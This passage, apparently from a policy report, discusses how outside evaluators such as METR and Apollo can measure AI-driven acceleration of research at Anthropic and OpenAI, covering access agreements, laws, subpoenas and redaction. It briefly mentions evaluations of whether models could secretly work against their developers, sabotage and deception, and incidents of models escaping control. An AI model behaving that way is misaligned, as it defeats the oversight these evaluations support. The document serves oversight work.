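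Two details could matter a great deal for measuring acceleration. The first is the list of allowed redactions. CNA gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture only as examples, so other categories could also be allowed. If the list were complete, METR could refuse any request for a redaction that wasn't on it.

The second is what METR may publish about. Its rights cover Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Someone could argue that growth in the computing used for experiments is ordinary business information, although it is important evidence about why research has sped up. Naming the acceleration of research and its causes in the agreement would be safer.

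### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

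Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and declined to discuss individual cases further.

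Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true if the three shared something that they considered part of the job but OpenAI considered forbidden.

That is a good reason to write the rules down. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". An agreement could list the topics staff may discuss, name someone to answer questions about the limits, and forbid punishing anyone who stays within them.

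An assessment can also be less reliable when employees keep quiet. Suppose one researcher in ten knows of a serious problem with the company's figures. An evaluator who interviews 15 researchers at random has a 79% chance of meeting at least one of them. If half of them keep quiet about the problem, the chance of hearing about it falls to 54%. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones.

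### OpenAI's agreements of November 16

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. None of the four projects measures how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

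Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This rule could keep Apollo from publishing a rumour as fact, but it would seriously hinder a study of acceleration. For example, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator couldn't publish that remark unless Anthropic confirmed it or other evidence established it.

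Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact the assessors but aren't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

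OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams.

The other three projects are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

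These projects are useful, and no law forced OpenAI to set them up, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. An employee studying how fast research is going could search Slack, question any colleague, and look up computing and headcount.

| Arrangement | Contact with staff | Who controls publication | Can the evaluator disclose removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Not covered | OpenAI approves in writing | Not covered |
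| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some technical staff | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Pre-approved staff, others through OpenAI | Apollo, after redactions | Yes, and their effect on its conclusions |
| Anthropic's first tier | Depends on the project | Anthropic approves | Not stated |
| METR in Anthropic's third tier | Staff encouraged to share information | METR, after redactions | Yes, and it can dispute them |

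For a study of acceleration, METR's terms at Anthropic are the best starting point in the table. An evaluator negotiating with another company could ask for the same terms, plus a complete list of grounds for redaction, a deadline for comments and a right to private interviews.

### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly deal with catastrophic risks and serious incidents. A company could double the pace of its research without being legally required to measure or report the change.

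| Law or agreement | Must companies measure AI-driven research? | Reports to government | Publication | What companies may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Summaries of risk from internal use, and serious incidents | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Trade secrets and security details |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Not its speed, but signatories must consider whether a model can automate it | A risk report on each covered model, and serious incidents | Summaries, where needed to deal with the risk | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
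| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Serious incidents | A safety framework | Trade secrets and security details |
| White House Accord | No | None | None | Anything |

**California.** SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the state law that comes closest to covering how companies use AI internally. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must also send summaries of any assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

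The definition of catastrophic risk limits what these summaries contain. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for instance by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't list faster research. A company might discuss it in a summary if it thinks acceleration makes a loss of control more likely, but can otherwise leave it out. The public can't request the summaries under the state's public records law.

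A company can also create a duty for itself. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company put an acceleration threshold and a method for measuring it into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce them. This gives companies some reason to leave such thresholds out, or to keep them in a separate voluntary policy.

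The rules on redaction are better than those in many contracts. A company that redacts a document it must publish has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. The law doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who gave METR the same information would have to rely on the company's policies or another law for protection.

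The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

The code is more specific about AI research than SB 53. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that companies must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. But a company can comply by testing what the model can do, for example on fixed research tasks. It doesn't have to measure how much faster its staff work with AI or how fast its models are improving.

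Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, without redactions except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary. The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand further information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to it, including its source code. It can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

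They are weakest for internal models, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies place on the European market. A model that speeds up research in California and never becomes a product may fall outside them, although it could be the main reason for the acceleration. If an internal model helped to build a released one, the Commission might still ask about it when investigating the released model, but would have to show that the information was necessary.

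**New York's RAISE Act**, as amended this year, largely follows California's law. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the rules. Neither difference helps much with acceleration, which is gradual and not an incident. The office could become useful if it hires people who know which questions to ask.

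**Licensed evaluators.** California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws in September 2026. CNBC reports that one creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private groups that the government licenses to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* identifies the framework bill as SB 813. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

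The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, would use the same kind of organisation nationally. A licence shows the public who is qualified, but it doesn't by itself give an evaluator access to a company's records. To help measure acceleration, such a law would need to add research speed to what licensed evaluators check and give them a right to the data.

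President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page **White House Accord** on September 29. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. It is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

The Accord is so vague that it is easy to satisfy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's claim that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. That claim is probably true, even though none of the four projects includes the access that Altman had promised two months earlier.

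### What a legislature could obtain by subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Committees of the US Congress can issue one to a company if the information serves a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to regulate automated AI research. State legislatures have similar powers under their own laws. For acceleration at Anthropic, a committee could ask for:

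- the benchmark scores of every internal model, with the date when staff started using it
- records of headcount and of computing for training and experiments
- the private version of the August Risk Report
- METR's report as it stood before redaction, and any written objections to the redactions

A committee's experts could use the first two items to recalculate the 1.9 figure and test whether hiring or computing explains it. They could use the others to judge METR's reasoning for the 80% figure.

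A company has no general right to withhold trade secrets from Congress, although committees often agree to read sensitive papers in private. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator doesn't block a subpoena either. OpenAI's published contract excerpts allow disclosures required by law, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. If other contracts have the same exception, a subpoena could let an evaluator hand over evidence that it couldn't volunteer. METR's president, Chris Painter, has given the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident, according to METR's *Updates*.

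A committee needs enough votes or a willing chair to issue a subpoena. If a company refuses to comply, the House or Senate can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but an administration that favours self-policing may not want to. Enforcing the subpoena in court can take months or years. The threat of a subpoena may work faster, because a company may prefer to negotiate over which documents it provides.

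Committees then have to decide what to publish. The Constitution largely protects members of Congress who disclose documents in official proceedings, so a committee could publish evidence that a company had redacted. But competitors and foreign governments would read it too, so a committee could publish only the acceleration estimate, the reasons for it and a list of what it had withheld, and let a few independent experts read the rest.

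Frequent subpoenas might also make the evidence worse. Staff may tell an evaluator less if a senator could later read the interview notes, and companies may write less down. A committee could reduce staff's reluctance to talk by asking for company records and leaving out the names of people who spoke in confidence.

Lawsuits are another way to get internal documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over what he describes as 80 incidents of lost control. His office can demand records relevant to that case, which may include monitoring data but probably not a history of how fast OpenAI's models improved.

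A subpoena can produce only testimony and records that already exist. If a company never recorded when its staff began using each model, a committee can't recover the dates. It also can't order the company to run a randomised trial retroactively. A legislature that wants this evidence in 2028 would have to pass a law requiring companies to start recording it now.

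## What gets withheld, and how to publish results despite it

A company that lets an evaluator measure its research may still want to withhold much of the evidence from publication. It has good reasons to withhold details of how it trains models, which are valuable to competitors, and descriptions of its safeguards, which can help an attacker. Other reasons are less respectable, such as not wanting to admit that a safety threshold is close. Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell why a given passage was removed.

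### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

The best-documented case is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists several of the redacted items, and thezvi adds that METR had to replace its detailed description of the data with a summary. Sorted by question, the published and redacted material looks like this:

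| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are models improving? | Benchmark index scores, including those of unreleased models, and the estimate of 1.9 | Estimates of acceleration in training |
| What caused the change? | The guess that AI caused 80% of it, the finding on training compute, and some remarks from staff | The split of progress between computing, data and algorithms, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
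| Will it continue? | The conclusion that METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months | The analysis of several bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
| What did METR look at? | A summary | The detailed description |

Readers get some answer to every question, but they can only really dispute the first answer. That is roughly what happened. Toby Ord could propose 1.4 instead of 1.9 because the benchmark scores were public, but nobody outside can do the same for the 80%.

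Some redactions withhold almost nothing that matters to readers. The unreleased models appear as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, each with the month its training finished. According to The Indian Express, METR understands that Anthropic uses different codenames internally. The trend depends on scores and dates, so readers don't need the real names.

Losing the split between computing, data and algorithms is much worse, because the split bears directly on what caused the acceleration. It is also hard to redact in part. Suppose an index rises by 19 points in a year, with 8 points from computing, 4 from data and 7 from algorithms. A company that wants to hide only the 7 can't publish the total and the other two figures, because anyone can subtract. If it publishes the total, it also has to hide the figure for computing or data, even if neither is secret.

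METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because the conclusion depends on who weighs the evidence. If the missing pages contained one clear measurement, another team would probably interpret it the same way, and METR's summary would be nearly as good as the original. METR said that its report fell short of evidence transparency, which means publishing enough evidence for readers to judge the conclusions themselves.

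### Would the evidence help rivals go faster?

Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still assessing the tradeoff.

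The roadmap argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's profits. A charity that had found a much faster way to build AI, and feared the consequences, would have the same reason to keep quiet. But the argument applies only to evidence that rivals don't already have and could use.

McCandlish's argument fits some of the redacted items much better than others. It fits an analysis of bottlenecks well, because a rival could use one to decide which limits to spend money on and which to ignore. It also fits the split between computing, data and algorithms. It fits forecasts for future models less well. A predicted benchmark score would help a competitor time its own product launch, but it wouldn't show how to build the model, so withholding it sounds more like ordinary commercial secrecy.

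Part of the roadmap is public anyway. Rodriguez quotes a researcher from METR's report who said that people find promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing "what sticks". The report's main conclusion may be more useful to rivals than details like this. A company that doubted whether coding agents were worth the money can now read an outside evaluator's guess that AI caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, so the company evidently accepts that some findings should be public even if rivals benefit.

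Cotra had argued for evidence transparency six weeks before METR's report came out. In her view, outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators like METR aren't lying, but they shouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. She expects three benefits from publishing the evidence:

- AI companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. They mostly learn about each other from public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with competitors is difficult both socially and legally.
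- Scientists outside the companies could take part in debates about safety standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from going faster.
- Readers could tell which evaluators are competent and which are just friendly to the company.

Competitors' ability to copy published work becomes a problem when the work is about speeding up AI research. If a competitor reads a detailed account of how Anthropic monitors its agents and builds the same thing, everyone is probably safer. But a competitor could also copy the methods in an equally detailed account of how Anthropic made its training research faster, and McCandlish's objection is strongest for this kind of detail.

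Cotra's other two arguments are stronger. Outside scientists can't tell whether 80% is a sensible figure without seeing more of the reasoning, and readers can't judge how well METR weighed evidence they haven't seen. McCandlish doesn't really answer either point, but says these drawbacks are worth accepting.

The two disagree less than they seem to. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around redactions of intellectual property and can't reach perfect transparency. Neither offers a rule for deciding which passages to remove. A reasonable one would be to publish how much research has sped up and withhold how the company did it. A rival would learn little about the company's methods from the size of the acceleration, the uncertainty, AI's share, and the strength of the evidence for each. The company could keep secret which stage of training improved most and which technique was responsible.

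Comparing teams that adopted AI early with teams that adopted it late would provide good evidence about what caused the speed-up, but it would also show rivals where AI helps most. The evaluator could publish the comparison with the teams labelled A to F, so that readers could see whether the early adopters sped up first without learning what any of them worked on.

Anthropic should also separate McCandlish's two reasons, because it has a commercial interest in the same secrecy that it defends on safety grounds, and it decides how far the safety argument applies. It could label each redaction as "commercial", "could speed up rivals", "security" or "privacy". A commercial redaction might then expire after a year. If a passage is withheld because it could speed up rivals, someone without a stake in the company should read it and say whether it would help a competent researcher elsewhere.

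### Security

A description of a weakness is most useful to an attacker while the weakness still exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such weakness. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but contractors' chats went without them until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its Risk Report on August 14, after the gap had closed.

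Publishing it a year earlier would have told any malicious contractor that the filters were off. By August the information was of little use to an attacker, but outsiders could still learn from the mistake. The same approach would work for many security problems that an evaluator finds. The company fixes the problem, and the evaluator then describes it by a date agreed in advance.

Acceleration figures raise fewer security problems, because knowing a growth rate doesn't help anyone break into a data centre. Some of the evidence behind the figures is more sensitive, such as where a company keeps its unreleased models and which staff can reach them. Confirming that an internal model is much better than anything on sale could also make it a more attractive target, though Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August and said it had no plans to release the model. Security therefore justifies removing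 names, locations and access arrangements from a report on acceleration, but rarely the figures themselves.

### The August Risk Report and the factor of 2

A company that isn't ready for the duties attached to a threshold has a reason to word its estimates carefully. For example, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal by the time it reaches its acceleration threshold.

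In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. In the private version, which Brinsa quotes, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which got 1.97 from one of the private indicators, thought the models of July 15 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below 2. If it was about as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9, and the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. This is only a rough illustration. The 1.97 came from a single indicator, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the company might reasonably have put the chance at 25% or 30%. Even then, a reader would want to know about that chance, and "less than 2" leaves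 it out.

The private sentence doesn't seem to contain anything worth protecting. It mentions no technique, model or amount of computing, and a rival would learn from it only that Anthropic wasn't sure. McCandlish was defending the November redactions, and neither of his reasons would justify leaving this sentence out. Anthropic may have had some other reason, or the authors may have shortened the text for the public without thinking about the threshold.

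thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, assuming it didn't silently omit the worst. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company can evidently publish a lot of embarrassing material and still be vague about the one number its policy depends on. Readers of such a report should check the sentences about thresholds first, and not be too impressed by its length.

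Anthropic's later statements appeared in several documents, some of them for investors in its planned stock market listing. Zinner compares them:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public Risk Report | AI has sped up research by less than a factor of 2 |
| By November 8 | Amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
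| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two positions can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. But a researcher who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic was still below its threshold, while an investor who read the prospectus a day later would have thought the opposite.

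A company could easily fix this by keeping one dated page for each threshold, with its current position, its central estimate and its chance of being wrong, and copying that wording into every other document. The page should also give the company's next step. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has so far said only that it is evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

### When evaluators leave things out

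Evaluators hold things back too. Concern for future access influenced METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident, and that concern is reasonable. An evaluator that omits a tenth of its findings but gets access to four companies may tell the public more than one that publishes everything but gets access to only one. But the omitted tenth will probably include whatever would embarrass the companies most.

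Readers also cannot spot this kind of omission. An evaluator can say that a company removed a paragraph, but there is no redaction to report when the evaluator softens a sentence before anyone else sees it or decides not to write it. METR and Redwood deserve credit for mentioning the influence, because nobody could have found it by reading the report.

Cotra gives a more favourable account of the same report. She says evidence transparency was METR's guiding aim, and that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. This could be true even if METR and Redwood softened parts of the text, as long as those parts didn't matter much. But Cotra works at METR, and outsiders can't check whether her account is right.

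She also mentions omissions that have nothing to do with diplomacy. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code, and she cites limited capacity as well as redactions among the obstacles to full transparency. When an evaluator uses AI systems to search a large set of records, the prompts can greatly affect the results. A search for "signs of deception" could return quite different messages from a search for "statements that the agent knew were false". Evaluators should publish their prompts by default, after removing confidential details about the company's systems.

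A report with no redactions isn't necessarily more open than one with some. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. But they describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

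Anthropic had much less to redact there than in the acceleration study, where METR had seen training data, forecasts and hiring records. An evaluator could avoid redactions entirely by never asking for anything sensitive, so comparing what readers learn from each report is more useful than counting redactions. Readers learn more about how fast research is going from the November assessment, even though it is heavily redacted.

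The veto matters even if the company doesn't use it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, five of them critical, and blocks three of the critical ones. Readers see seven reviews, two of them critical and none redacted, and conclude that the company is doing fairly well.

Evaluators can protect themselves against some of this pressure. Before the company sees a draft, they could write down their conclusions and the ten or so most important pieces of evidence, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. That person could later compare it with the published report and say whether the evaluators had weakened anything important. This would take an afternoon, and evaluators who expect the comparison would probably soften their findings less.

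### Ways to publish part of the evidence

An evaluator who can't publish everything can still do much better than a bare conclusion. The main options leave different things on trust:

| Method | What readers learn | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A range | The rough size of a figure | That nobody chose the range to hide something |
| An index | How fast something grew | The definitions, and that the starting point was normal |
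| A list of redactions and their effect | Which conclusions depend on hidden evidence | The evaluator's reading of that evidence |
| Delayed release | All the evidence, but later | The conclusions until then |
| A full copy for a government body | Whatever officials decide to say about it | The officials' skill and willingness to speak up |
| A second reader | Whether another expert agrees | Both experts, and the company's choice of evidence |

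Ranges are simple, but the choice of endpoints can mislead. An estimate of 1.97 could be published as "1.5 to 2", which sounds safely below a threshold of 2, or as "1.7 to 2.3", which doesn't. If the estimate's uncertainty includes the threshold, the published range must too. The evaluator should also say whether a range is wide because the estimate is uncertain or because the company wanted it vague.

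An index suits figures whose absolute size is secret. For example, a company could show that its training compute grew at a steady rate without revealing how many chips it has. If it published index values of 100, 150 and 225 for three successive years, readers could see that its compute grew by half each year.

The protection is fairly weak, though. A competitor who learns from a leak or a satellite image that the middle value was 300,000 chips can work out that the others were 200,000 and 450,000. A company worried about this could publish only the two growth rates, rounded to the nearest 10%. Readers also have to trust that the company counted the same things each year.

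Readers can use a list of redactions to judge how much of a conclusion they have to take on trust. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, METR described the redactions in one sentence, saying that none of the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where noted. A sentence like that is enough if it's true. The November assessment needed a table, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

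Such a list should also include which way the redacted evidence moved the evaluator's conclusion. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the finding of a doubling more seriously, which is more useful to a reader than learning that the evidence was "important". An evaluator can also give two estimates, one from all the evidence and one from the published evidence alone. METR did something similar in its May review of Anthropic's February argument. The closer the two estimates are, the less the redactions matter and the less readers have to trust the evaluator.

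The list should also include records the evaluator asked for but never got, because readers can't learn of those refusals from the redactions in the final text.

Delayed release works because secrets go out of date. If rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic has, an insight that would once have stayed useful for a year might last only six months. Evidence released a year late won't help anyone decide what to do now, but it would let other scientists check whether METR had interpreted it sensibly, and an evaluator who expects that check has a good reason to be careful. The release date needs to be in the contract, because a company can always find a reason to wait longer.

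Giving a government body a full copy would let someone with public duties examine the evidence. thezvi wants Congress to ask for METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A specialist who has trained large models could test the reasoning behind the 80% in a few days, but an office without such people would have a 100-page document it couldn't evaluate, and attackers would have one more system to break into. The public would learn little unless the office could also publish a verdict on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

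Having a second reader check the redactions has worked in practice. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its report. METR judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) again had access to the redacted text, and to other nonpublic evidence, when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

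An outside reviewer must also judge whether the redactions are justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on private evidence, including five passages missing from the public version, but didn't cover whether Anthropic was right to withhold such evidence. Readers of the review therefore know that someone has seen the material, but not whether it could have been made public.

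METR conducted the November assessment, so someone else would have to be the second reader. Apollo Research or a university specialist could read the 100 pages and publish a one-page opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. This would take far less work than repeating the study.

We can roughly estimate how much a second evaluator would help. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has doubled its pace, and that a good evaluator reports a doubling in 80% of cases where there is one and 30% of cases where there isn't. One report of a doubling should raise the reader's estimate to 73%, and a second, from an evaluator whose mistakes are independent of the first's, should raise it to 88%. The real gain would be smaller because both evaluators would depend on the same company's records, and if the company left out a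 model, both would probably be wrong.

Most of these methods take little enough effort that they can be combined. A sensible minimum would be a list of redactions with two estimates, indices for the main inputs, a second reader and a release date. Anthropic could have agreed to all of these in November without giving rivals a roadmap, as long as the indices were coarse enough.

### A model summary

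The following one-page summary is for an invented company, and all the figures are invented. It assumes that the company's acceleration threshold is 2.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Are the company's models improving faster, and how much of the change is due to AI? |
| Periods compared | July 2025 to June 2026, and July 2026 to June 2027 |
| Acceleration | 1.75 (the capability index rose by 12 points in the first year and 21 in the second). The 95% interval is 1.4 to 2.3, and other reasonable methods gave 1.2 to 2.6. |
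| Estimate from published evidence alone | 1.5, because the public can't see two of the unreleased models |
| Threshold | The company says it hasn't met the threshold. The evaluators see a 30% chance that the true acceleration is above 2. |
| AI's share of the increase | The three evaluators guessed 40%, 60% and 75%. The published evidence isn't enough for an estimate. |
| Training compute (June 2025, 2026, 2027) | 100, 160, 256. It grew by 60% each year, so faster growth in compute isn't the cause. |
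| Research staff (same dates) | 100, 120, 156. Growth rose from 20% to 30%, so hiring may explain part of the increase. |
| Limits | The index covers only tasks that a program or a model can grade. Messier research may have sped up less. |
| Redacted as commercial | Computing by project. No effect on the conclusions. |
| Redacted because it could speed up rivals | The stages of training that improved most. All three guesses about AI's share depend on this. The company will release it in September 2028. |
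| Redacted for security | Names and locations of unreleased models. No effect on the conclusions. |
| Refused to the evaluators | Forecasts for the next model. The evaluators therefore make no forecast. |
| Left out by the evaluators | Names of the 18 staff interviewed. The prompts and code are public. |
| Company's comments | The company had 15 working days and asked for 14 changes. The evaluators made 11, none of which altered a conclusion. |
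| Second reader | Read the full report and the evaluators' dated first conclusions. Found no weakening, considered one commercial redaction unnecessary, and would put AI's share at 50%. |
| Payment and ties | A pooled fund paid for the work. One evaluator used to work for the company and has sold all shares in it. |
| Next update | December 2027, with the same index and baseline |
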